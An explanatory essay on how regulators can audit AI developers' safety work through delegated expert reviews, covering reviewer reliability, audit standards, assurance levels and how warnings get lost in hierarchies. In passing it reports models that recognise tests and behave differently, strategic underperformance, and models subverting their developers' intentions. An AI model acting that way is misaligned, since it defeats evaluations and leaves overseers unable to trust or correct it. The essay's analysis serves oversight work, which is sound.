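# How regulators can audit AI developers' safety work through delegated expert reviews

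## Who checks whom when experts review safety work

Companies that build advanced AI systems also do most of the work of assessing whether those systems are dangerous and limiting the danger. A regulator judging whether this work is good enough can check only a little of it with its own staff. For the rest, it relies on people who know the subject better than it does, so its decision can be no better than their reports.

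A review of safety work involves three parties. The *overseer*, normally a regulator, must decide whether the safety work is adequate. The *developer* is the company that built the system and did the safety work. The *reviewer* is the person or organisation that examines the work and reports on it. In a *delegated expert review*, the overseer uses the reviewer's report instead of doing its own examination. *Reliance* means acting on the report's conclusion without repeating the reviewer's examination. An overseer has most reason to fear a *false pass*, which is a report that inadequate safety work is adequate.

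Reviewers differ in whom they answer to. A *subordinate expert* answers to the overseer, either as its employee or as its authorised delegate inside a firm. An *external expert* comes from an organisation separate from both the overseer and the developer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, supplies external experts. Since October 2026, a few of its staff have also been *embedded evaluators*, who work inside a developer with access to internal systems, documents or staff.

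No law yet requires developers to submit to outside evaluation, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. California has passed legislation for standards and a registry of evaluators. Some public bodies do draw on outside experts. METR, for example, lists technical assistance to the European AI Office and a partnership with the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. But most of the reviews in 2025 and 2026 had no regulator overseeing them, so they are better evidence of what a regulator would get from such reports than of what happens when a regulator relies on them.

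### What there is to review

Most safety work starts with tests. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes a two-stage process. The developer first measures whether a model crosses a capability threshold tied to severe harm, such as being able to substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, then tests whether they work and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Other tests look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned.

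Security is a separate job. The developer has to keep thieves away from the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and saboteurs away from the systems around it. Safety work also produces several kinds of document. A safety framework is a published policy that commits the company to precautions when its models reach certain capabilities. A system card accompanies a new model and usually reports some test results. A risk report, which Anthropic, for example, issues periodically, sets out the evidence and reasoning for a conclusion about how much danger the company's systems pose. Decisions underlie all of this work, including who approved a release, on what evidence and under what deadline. Decisions often leave thinner records than tests do, and an outsider will usually find them harder to examine.

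### How evidence reaches the person who decides

Test results pass through several people before they reach the official who makes a decision, and each person chooses what to keep. Suppose an engineer at a developer tests whether a new model can help a novice grow a pathogen. A colleague turns the test logs into a score, and the risk team turns the score into a sentence in the risk report. The reviewer reads that sentence, perhaps with the score, the logs or both, and writes a paragraph about it. The developer may then ask for *redaction*, the removal of information before the report reaches some or all of its readers. An analyst at the regulator condenses what is left into a briefing for the official. The official would want to know that two runs crashed and that the team dropped them from the average, but the engineer who knows this is several people away.

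Redaction can remove much of the evidence from a published review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up AI research at that company. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding what could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed this and printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know the conclusion and roughly how much evidence is missing, but they cannot retrace the reasoning. That matters a good deal here because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator might be better placed to retrace the reasoning if it received the full report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler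 and colleagues (2026) propose that full reports go to company boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

The other end of the chain is changing too, since the work may no longer start with a person. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so staff build tools to monitor the agents instead. These are the company's own figures, and they cover the whole company, not its safety teams in particular. If the safety teams work the same way, some evidence enters the chain without anyone at the developer having read it in full.

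### Evaluation, verification and audit

Reviewers may carry out verification, evaluation or audits, and a regulator that confuses these terms will misread the reports it receives. Brundage and colleagues define *verification* as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and give the example of a figure for the computing power used to train a model. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. In an *audit*, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards.

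Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 31% on a virology test, below the 50% at which its framework requires extra safeguards. A verifier would check the logs and confirm the 31%. An evaluator would give the model a virology test, perhaps with better prompts, and might get 55%. Both results can be correct. An auditor would want to know both, and also whether the company chose its prompts in good faith, whether 50% is a defensible threshold, and who would have had to delay a launch if the score had been higher. An official would be wrong to conclude that the model is safe because a reviewer "verified" the score, since the reviewer confirmed only that the developer reported it accurately.

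The same authors reserve the term *frontier AI audit* for third-party work that includes both evaluation and verification and relies on deep, secure access to non-public information. ("Frontier" means no more than a year behind the most capable systems.) They wrote that auditing in this sense did not yet exist as of December 2025. But they also counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. The two statements seem slightly inconsistent. A charitable reading is that there had been isolated audits but no established practice.

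### Systems, practices and arguments

To review an AI system, reviewers give the model tasks or questions and record what it does, using their own methods or re-running the developer's tests. When they re-run tests, they usually pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum reports that this often reveals implementation errors, biased scoring or a model that reacts strongly to small changes in wording. However, tests may show little about how a model behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the test settings. The problem is worse when models recognise a test and change their behaviour.

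A review of practices checks whether the company does what it has committed to do. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes one version, in which an outside party assesses whether a developer follows its own framework. Such a review can reveal that a required test never took place, which testing the model would not show. Brundage and colleagues give another reason to look at the whole organisation. They warn against "abstraction errors", meaning judgements of overall risk based on one component examined alone. For example, a model that the company never releases can still do harm inside it. Compliance alone does not show that a developer's practices are adequate, because a developer can fully comply with a weak framework.

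Reviewers can also check the developer's own argument. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "holistic review", in which the reviewer examines the safety claims, evidence and assumptions and traces whether the conclusions follow. This can expose a weak inference or an unstated assumption, and it needs no access to the model. But a reviewer who only reads the argument takes the developer's test results as given, and may find no flaw in the reasoning even if faulty test software produced those results.

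Actual engagements mix these. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, another evaluation nonprofit, place a team of six inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the four claims the team will assess: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Testing the models provides direct evidence about the second claim, but checking whether any model attempted subversion last summer requires company records from that time, if anyone kept them.

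Developers also hire outside experts to design specialised tests or provide extra staff in busy periods. These experts are not reviewers, even if a system card lists them as such. An expert who designed a biology test, for example, has done part of the safety work, and somebody else should review it.

### Why regulators delegate

Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise, to adapt to new kinds of model and to match the pace of private companies. They conclude that private organisations should do most of the auditing under public supervision. Several of them work for organisations that would do that auditing, including METR and Apollo, so they have a stake in this conclusion. They also report that British and American government testers found problems which developers fixed before release. Governments can evidently do some of this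 work, but it is unclear how much.

Experts are scarce. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said her difficulty is finding talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. An agency on public pay scales would presumably find hiring harder. It would also need experts in many fields. A set of guidelines for policymakers, described in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, lists privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety among the fields a proper evaluation draws on. At best, delegation lets several overseers share the few experts there are.

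Developers tend to cite confidentiality as the reason for having experts review their safety work. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to evaluators, who share evidence and reasoned conclusions. This explains why the public cannot check the work itself, but it is a weaker explanation of why a regulator cannot, since a legislature can give a regulator both the power to demand documents and the duty to keep them secret. A practical difficulty remains, because the information that companies guard as intellectual property can be the same information that bears on a model's risk, as one person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Someone who understands these items has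 to argue over them one by one.

A third difficulty is the shortage of time, which delegation mostly passes on to the reviewer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days of access to GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, but got four. According to the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), many also share one access point with a cap on usage, which rules out large tests in the time available.

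There is also a lot to check, and evaluators have few staff to do it. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, has about 30, CNBC reported in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is more than a hundred for every person at METR, and the gap has been widening. METR had 20 employees in early 2024, when TIME published *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, so it has grown to at most two and a half times that size. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 at the end of that year, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026), and has grown more than fivefold since. METR's funding has started to increase. CNBC put its recent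 commitments at around $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

The headcounts somewhat overstate the mismatch, because many of those 5,300 people sell software or handle contracts, and large firms such as Accenture have also begun to offer evaluation. The number of reviewers working inside a developer may be more informative. METR has six at Anthropic, Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, for *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the reading. He offers no figures for this, but the worry is reasonable.

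### Two hundred claims

In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a risk report containing 200 checkable safety claims. A claim is checkable if some fact would make it false and an outsider could discover that fact through a log, a system or a person. Its claims might be that the model refused a given share of dangerous requests in a certain test, that only 40 employees can copy the weights, and that a named executive read the test results before approving the release. A team of six external experts examines the report and accepts all 200 claims, but the regulator's own staff have time to recheck only 20 of them.

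Six people is a realistic team size, but it is less clear that they could check 200 claims. Apollo's team of six has four months to check four claims. Those four are far broader than a claim about a refusal rate, and any of them might break down into dozens of checkable claims, so the two workloads may be closer than they look. The regulator would still want to know how many of the 200 claims the team tested, and how many it only read and found plausible.

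If the reviewers accept all 200 claims, the result is hard to interpret. The developer may have been careful and every claim may be true. Or the reviewers may have run out of time, trusted the same faulty logs as the developer, or avoided a quarrel with a company whose cooperation they will need next year. The claims also differ in importance, since a false one about who can copy the weights could matter more than thirty small errors in test scores. And even if all 200 are true, the safety work could be inadequate, because the developer chose what to make claims about and the list will omit any danger that nobody at the company thought to test for.

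The regulator has a few ways to learn more. It can order a *back-check*, in which someone else repeats part of the team's work to test the team. It can carry out a *direct inspection*, examining systems, records or premises itself. It may also learn something through an *informal check*, such as a conversation with an engineer or a tip from outside the set procedure. All of these take time, and the regulator's staff have enough for 20 claims. The regulator must therefore decide how far to rely on the team, what to look at directly, and what it can infer from the results about the other 180 claims.

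## When an expert's report justifies reliance

When six experts accept all 200 of a developer's claims, the regulator learns what the experts concluded. To infer that the claims are true, and to act on them, it needs an argument with five premises:

1. Competence: the reviewer can judge the matter.
2. Access: the reviewer saw the evidence that bears on it.
3. Candour: the reviewer reported what it believed.
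4. Transmission: the reviewer's doubts reached the overseer.
5. Relevance: the reviewer answered the question the overseer has to decide.

If all five premises hold, the overseer has good reason to rely on the report, though it may still be wrong, because competent and honest people with full access make mistakes. If any premise fails, strength in the other four does not make up for it.

A regulator cannot tell from a reviewer's conclusion alone whether it is safe to rely on. Suppose a reviewer confirms that only 40 employees can copy a model's weights, and the regulator decides not to demand stricter security. The reviewer may have sent biologists, who read the list of permissions correctly but did not know that an administrator can add herself to it. It may have sent security engineers who would have spotted this, but the developer showed them the list for only one of three data centres.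 The engineers may have seen all three lists and suspected that the true number was nearer 400, but written 40 because they wanted to be invited back. They may have written "40, though we could not check contractors", but whoever prepared the regulator's briefing dropped the second half. Or the number may be correct, but the regulator needed to know whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights.

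Access, candour and transmission depend largely on the terms of the review, such as what the developer must show, who pays the reviewer and who edits the report. Competence and relevance can be lacking even when those terms are ideal.

### How much a pass is worth

A premise can also hold partly. An example with invented numbers shows how much a reviewer's pass should then raise the regulator's confidence in a claim. Suppose that 80% of claims like these are sound, meaning that a full investigation would bear them out, and that a reviewer passes 95% of the sound claims and 40% of the unsound ones. Of 200 claims, the reviewer would pass 152 of the 160 sound ones and 16 of the 40 unsound ones. Since 152 of the 168 passed claims are sound, a pass raises the regulator's confidence from 80% to about 90%. If the reviewer passed only 10% of unsound claims, it would pass 4 of them instead of 16,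 and a pass would raise confidence to about 97%.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before the review, the odds that a claim is sound are 4 to 1. A pass multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of passing a sound claim divided by the chance of passing an unsound one:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound)

For the weaker reviewer, the ratio is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, which gives odds of 9.5 to 1. For the stricter one, it is 9.5, which gives odds of 38 to 1. If the weaker reviewer passed every sound claim, its odds would rise only to 10 to 1, or 91%. A regulator therefore gains much more from a reviewer that catches unsound claims than from one that never rejects sound ones. The regulator's confidence also depends on how many of the developer's claims are sound to begin with. If only half of a careless developer's claims are sound,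 the regulator can be about 70% confident in a claim that the weaker reviewer passes.

These rates do not fit the team that accepted all 200 claims. A reviewer who passes 95% of sound claims and 40% of unsound ones would have rejected about 32 of them. Either the developer's claims were much better than the regulator assumed, or the team passes almost anything. If it passes everything, a pass leaves confidence in a claim at 80%. A more innocent explanation is that the team may have found many problems that the developer fixed before the report was published. Brundage and colleagues note that audits of frontier developers are collaborative in practice and leave room for such fixes. The regulator should therefore ask for a list of any repairs.

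### When a second reviewer helps

A second reviewer can help make up for a weak first one if the two don't make the same errors. Suppose a second team also passes 95% of sound claims and 40% of unsound ones. If the two teams' errors are independent, both will pass only 16% of the unsound claims, and a pass from each raises confidence in a claim from 90% to about 96%. If they make the same errors, the second pass adds nothing and confidence stays at 90%.

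In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) argues that a second expert's agreement with the first adds evidence for a claim only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. The extreme case of agreement that adds nothing is a guru's follower, who believes whatever the guru believes. Even someone who agrees with the first expert only 40% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same for the first expert's true and false beliefs.

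Most pairs of reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. If the second team passes 95% of the sound claims that the first team passed and 70% of the unsound ones, the odds rise from 9.5 to about 12.9 to 1. The second review then raises confidence only modestly, from 90% to 93%.

Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can strengthen the case for a conclusion. The second expert may reach it by a separate route, such as an independent experiment. Or they may start from the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and agree only after answering them. In AI safety, a second team that writes its own tests is taking a separate route, but a team that reruns the first team's software on the same model is doing neither, and will repeat any fault in the scoring.

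Separate tests do not remove every shared error, because some errors come from the model. A model that detects it is being tested and behaves well for that reason can mislead two teams even if they work independently. A team that reviews records of the model's behaviour in ordinary internal use would be less exposed to this error, so the regulator may gain more from a different kind of evidence than from another team running tests.

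People can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. Goldman points out that experts in one field are very often influenced by the same third parties. AI evaluation is a small field, and the paper by Brundage and colleagues has authors from METR, Apollo Research and the nonprofit Transluce, among many others. A regulator might hire two of these organisations as separate checks, even though some of their staff have already worked out together how such checks should be done. Shared standards may well improve every review, but the regulator should still ask how two teams reached their conclusions before counting them as two independent checks.

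### Whether anyone can judge the matter

Goldman says an expert must hold a substantial body of true beliefs about the field and be able to use them to answer new questions. Being slightly less wrong than the public is not enough. He also allows for a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it, but may be wrong about the main questions. AI safety has experts in the weaker sense, but whether it has them in the stronger sense depends on the question.

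Evaluators have openly acknowledged the limits of AI evaluation. Anka Reuel, who studies the subject at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Results have more sources of variation when the test covers a system instead of a single model, and more still when it covers several interacting agents. "It's a mess," she said. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, said it is hard to tell at any given time whether the evaluations are sufficient. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Brundage and colleagues had already said in January 2026 that they expected more capable systems to be more likely to underperform strategically.

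The same people still see value in evaluation. Stosz considers the results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Despite his doubts about tests, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current systems complete tasks in ways people don't want, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task.

Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* raises a broader doubt, citing evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance, and that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases. This seems too pessimistic about much safety work. An engineer who finds from a test log that the developer miscounted the refusals is checking a record rather than guessing under uncertainty, and a novice would have missed the error.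 Mizrahi's point applies more strongly to forecasts, such as a judgement that a model will not sabotage its developer's research over the coming year.

A regulator should therefore assess a review team's competence separately for each claim instead of reaching a single verdict. The team that examined the 200 claims may be excellent at checking test scores, adequate at assessing computer security, and no better than anyone else at predicting what the model will do next spring.

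### How an outsider can choose between experts

A regulator that cannot assess an issue directly may still be able to assess how reliable the experts are. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes these two options for a layperson facing experts who disagree. Goldman takes the second and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to rate experts, signs of interest or bias, and track records. A regulator has more resources than Goldman's layperson, since it employs some technical staff and may have legal powers, but it will need this sort of evidence wherever its own knowledge is insufficient.

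A layperson usually cannot check the technical steps in an expert's argument, but Goldman suggests that they can watch a dispute between experts. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections standing, that is some sign that the first knows more. A quick and polished answer is a much weaker sign, because coaching can produce one. In AI safety, however, the regulator most needs help with a false pass, where there is no dispute to watch because the developer and the reviewer agree and are both wrong. The regulator could create a dispute by paying another team to attack the first team's conclusion, although the second team would have little to work with if the developer had redacted the evidence.

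Agreement from other experts is good evidence only to the extent that those experts are independent. Goldman treats appraisals and credentials as a form of this agreement, because a body that awards a credential confirms that the holder has mastered the methods it considers basic. A credential based on poor methods is therefore poor evidence of expertise. He cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession, where many people had credentials but their expertise was doubtful.

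AI evaluators have few credentials so far. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body to oversee auditors and an accreditation programme with several tiers. In the meantime, some evaluators follow AEF-1, the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed how little time it had with GPT-6 Astra. The standard includes questions about evaluation conditions and conflicts of interest, and the answers are useful, but they don't establish whether the evaluator is competent. Accreditation would help establish that only partly, because for now it would certify people in methods that evaluators themselves consider inadequate.

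Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could have causes other than bias, for example if companies mostly fund trials of drugs that already look promising, but it is large enough to justify asking who pays for an AI review. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to detect. Goldman's example is a research community that exaggerates the strength of its evidence to attract money. AI evaluators volunteered to NPR that their evidence is weak, which counts against the simplest form of this suspicion. But an evaluator who wanted more work would also say "we need more time and more access".

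Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. Laypeople can use it because a claim that only experts can assess today may become easy to check later. Ordinary people in 2000 could not tell whether an eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right deserves trust, even from people who cannot follow the calculations.

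Regulators can seldom rely on track records like these when they judge AI reviewers. Reviewers have had only a few years to build them, and a good result on a chatbot from 2024 is weak evidence of skill with an agent that works unsupervised for days. Many of their conclusions are also never tested. If a reviewer agrees that a model could not help a novice make a pathogen, and no novice ever does, the reviewer may have been right, or perhaps nobody tried. Later events do sometimes show whether a reviewer was right to pass a system, as when outsiders break a safeguard within a week of release. But these cases mostly concern products that the public can use, so they reveal much less about how well a reviewer judges a developer's internal security or decisions.

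### What auditors must do before using a specialist

Financial auditors face a smaller version of the regulator's problem. An auditor of an oil company cannot personally estimate how much oil is in the ground, so the auditor uses an engineer's estimate. Detailed rules govern how auditors use such work, but AI evaluators told NPR that no standards exist for how they work with AI companies or what their reports include.

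The *International Standard on Auditing 620* (ISA 620) requires auditors to understand the expert's field well enough to set the scope of the work and judge whether the result is adequate for their purposes. They must also evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity. IAASB (2026), the board that writes the standard, explains that capability is the ability to exercise competence in the circumstances of the job, which can depend on time and resources. In AI reviews, for example, SecureBio had to narrow its assessment because it had only four business days. A regulator that checked only its biologists' qualifications would have missed this limit.

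Under ISA 620 the auditor must also agree with the expert on the scope of the work, on who is responsible for what and on how they will communicate, in writing where appropriate. When the work is done, the auditor has to evaluate it:

- whether the findings are reasonable and consistent with the other evidence;
- whether any significant assumptions and methods are reasonable;
- whether any significant source data are relevant, complete and accurate.

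If the auditor concludes that an expert lacks the necessary competence or capabilities, or that nothing can reduce the threats to the expert's objectivity to an acceptable level, the auditor "shall not use the work of that expert". This explicit ban applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026) explains that the older text only implied it. The board had planned to cover this in guidance, but several respondents to its consultation wanted a requirement, partly so that auditors everywhere would act alike. Others asked the board to clarify that auditors may still use an expert whose objectivity is in question if they apply suitable safeguards, because experts are scarce in some countries. The standard already allows this, the board replied, but it has no similar provision for experts who lack competence.

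Under the guidance, ethical rules may also forbid auditors from using an expert's work if they cannot determine whether the expert is competent. A regulator that applied this strictly to AI would have to discard many reviews, because nobody can yet show who is competent on the hardest questions. It might then be left with only the developer's word, which seems worse. A more sensible rule for AI would let the regulator use such a report as one piece of evidence, but not as enough to settle the question.

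The American counterpart is *AS 1210*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of public companies and inspects the firms that carry them out. It covers outside specialists whom an audit firm engages. Auditors should look into the specialist's certification, reputation and experience with the type of work, and should not use anyone who lacks sufficient skill. The standard treats objectivity as a matter of degree, so if a specialist's ties to the company affect it, the auditor must either do more to evaluate the data, assumptions and methods or engage someone else. The auditor must ordinarily also do extra work when the specialist's report contains restrictions or disclaimers that affect its use. A regulator that received only the redacted version of METR's assessment of Anthropic would be in that position.

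Auditors do not always meet these standards. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) explains that when a specialist works for the company under audit, the auditor need not redo the specialist's work but must test the company's data and evaluate the assumptions and methods. The board's inspection staff had seen some auditors who simply filed the specialist's report, and others who tested the financial data given to the specialist but ignored the rest, such as geological measurements or a list of employees. A reviewer of AI tests would make the same mistake by recalculating a score from the logs without checking whether the logs include every run.

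The PCAOB staff give these as examples and do not say how common they are. The standards also contain no data on how often an auditor who follows every rule still accepts a bad estimate. The rules depend partly on professions that certify their members. Someone who tests whether a model deceives its developers has much less to show than a pension actuary, who can point to a qualification and a long record of similar calculations. A regulator that borrowed these rules would therefore have to put more effort into examining the work itself.

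### Whether the report answers the regulator's question

A regulator has to decide whether a developer's safety work is adequate, but reviewers usually examine something narrower, so even a flawless review may not be enough for that decision. Apollo's four claims about OpenAI, for instance, all concern models that subvert their developers' intentions. All four could be true even if OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse were useless. The danger is that the regulator will treat the result as a general clearance.

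The abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues warn against can arise in four ways. An audit may cover the best-known model and miss a riskier one, such as an internal tool with wider permissions than the public product. It may cover a configuration that the company later changes by adding a tool or loosening a filter, without changing the underlying model. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model refuses harmful requests in a chat but contributes to harm inside software that chains many actions. And a company may protect its public service well but leave the stored weights exposed, so that a thief can run the model without the safeguards.

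To limit such misreadings, they propose that audit findings state their assumptions and the conditions under which they hold, and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding. For example, a finding might hold only while the model has no internet access. This would help a regulator that receives a finished report. A regulator that commissions the review can do better by writing the expert's question, much as ISA 620 requires the auditor and the expert to agree on objectives at the outset. Asking "Could a well-funded attacker steal the weights?" would have prevented the misunderstanding about the 40 employees.

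Calling a safeguard "adequate" implies a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and knowing how models work gives experts no special authority over that judgement. Two reviewers might agree that a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts but disagree about whether to pass it. If the regulator sees only their verdicts, it will think they disagree about the facts. The regulator should ask reviewers for their estimates of the failure rate and the reasons behind them, then decide for itself how much risk to allow.

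### What an assurance level tells the regulator

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit supports and what it leaves unchecked. At each higher level, auditors need more time and access and take less on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can use | What the level claims | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with some safety filters on or off; a little internal information | Can detect some errors, mainly about one system; relies heavily on what the company provides | Possible now |
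| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; sample logs; internal documents; staff interviews | Covers company practices more broadly and relies less on company statements, but may miss deliberate deception | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to model internals; more continuous monitoring; authority to examine any area of concern | Can detect subtler errors and starts to address deception | Not yet feasible |
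| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for now. At AAL-1, the auditors run their own tests, read the documents they receive and interview key staff about how the company is governed. AAL-2 adds checks for specific ways in which an AAL-1 audit could go wrong. The auditors repeat a sample of the developer's tests to confirm that it ran them as described, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and develop statistical signatures to confirm that the deployed model is the one they audited.

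An official who saw "AAL-1" on a report would know that the auditors were poorly placed to catch a developer that set out to fool them, and could decide whether that was tolerable. The levels mainly indicate how much access the auditors had. They indicate less about competence, since a strong team and a mediocre one could both spend six months inside a company with the same documents.

A regulator cannot tell from an assurance level how often reports at that level are wrong. Brundage and colleagues define a level as a description of how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, and they distinguish the levels by time, access and method rather than by the rate of false passes. An error rate can be inferred from the auditors' confidence only if auditors who feel 95% sure are right about 95% of the time. The regulator can reasonably expect fewer false passes at AAL-2 than at AAL-1, because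 the auditors check more for themselves, but it cannot tell from the label whether the rate falls from 40% to 10% or only to 35%. In the earlier example, a pass would justify about 97% confidence if the rate fell to 10%, but just under 92% if it fell only to 35%.

The error rate will also differ between claims in the same audit. An AAL-1 team that can query a model freely may almost never be wrong about how often the model refuses dangerous requests, but may do little better than chance when judging who can copy the weights. A regulator that wants an error rate will have to measure it by giving reviewers claims that someone else has already established to be true or false.

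## Reports from subordinate experts

A regulator has the most control over subordinate experts, whether they are its own employees or its delegates inside a firm. In AI, official bodies so far rely on employees. The British AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation all have technical staff who test models or read developers' documents. A British researcher's findings must pass through the institute's leadership and a government department before reaching a minister, and the American and European routes are similar. Of the three, only the AI Office enforces a law on AI developers. Aviation regulators have for decades authorised companies' employees to act for them. No AI regulator appears to have done this, though one that cannot hire enough experts might consider it.

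### What a regulator gains from authority over experts

An employer can tell its experts which question to answer, so their reports are more likely to be relevant to the decision. If an engineer reports that a safeguard works, her superiors can ask what she tried, read her notes and have her test it again in another language.

A regulator's authority over an engineer on its staff does not guarantee that she is competent, nor does it give her access to the developer's systems, which requires legal powers or an agreement. It may even make her less candid, because the people who can demand her notes also decide on her promotion. If she thinks they want a quick approval, she has a reason to soften her doubts.

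Delegates inside a firm usually know the product better than the regulator's staff, and they see more of it. The regulator can set their procedures, ask them questions and withdraw their authority. However, the firm decides their pay, workload and prospects, and may control when they can speak to the regulator.

### How a report changes on its way up

Suppose an engineer at an AI regulator spends three weeks attacking a safeguard against biological misuse. She reports in a 30-page memo that the model refused 197 of 200 dangerous requests, but that she had no time to test long conversations, where she suspects the safeguard is much weaker. Her team leader writes that the model refused 98.5% of requests and that long conversations remain untested. The head of the division, who has 15 such summaries to combine, writes that the safeguard performed well, with some gaps in coverage. The official's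 briefing includes only the words "performed well". Nobody has lied, but the official doesn't learn that the engineer suspects a serious weakness in long conversations.

Managers shorten reports because their superiors have little time. They tend to cut the experts' doubts first, because the conclusion still makes sense without them and because managers may not know which doubts matter. Some also adjust a report to match what they think their superiors want, for instance when a minister has already publicly praised the developer.

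The economist Oliver Williamson modelled such losses in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He assumed that each layer of an organisation carries out only a fraction of what the layer above intends, so losses compound with each added layer. He thought information degraded in the same way, and cited an experiment in which a drawing of an owl became a drawing of a cat after 18 people had copied it in turn, each working from the previous person's version.

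Several layers can together lose most warnings even when each layer passes on most of those it receives. If each of four layers passes on a warning with 80% probability, independently of the others, the warning reaches the top with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. To get 80% of warnings to the top, each layer would have to pass on about 95% of the warnings it receives.

Inconvenient warnings are probably less likely than average to get through. Suppose each layer passes on 95% of convenient warnings, but only 65% of those that would delay a major release. If the engineers send equal numbers of both, the first layer still passes on 80% overall. After four layers, 81% of the convenient warnings reach the official, but only 18% of the inconvenient ones do. The official may receive a steady flow of warnings and wrongly conclude that the system works.

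These losses also reduce what an official can infer from silence. In the earlier example, 80% of a developer's claims are sound. Suppose an engineer warns about every unsound claim and never raises a false alarm. If her warnings had to get through only one layer, an official who heard nothing could be about 95% confident in a claim. With four layers, that confidence falls to about 87%.

### When an expert and a firm both gain from silence

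Experts may also withhold information deliberately. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) models a principal who hires a supervisor to watch an agent. In AI, these would be the regulator, the reviewer and the developer. The principal does not know how productive the agent is. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof, which he can hide but cannot forge. If the proof would cost the agent money, the agent has a reason to pay the supervisor to claim that he found nothing. The principal cannot distinguish this claim from an honest one.

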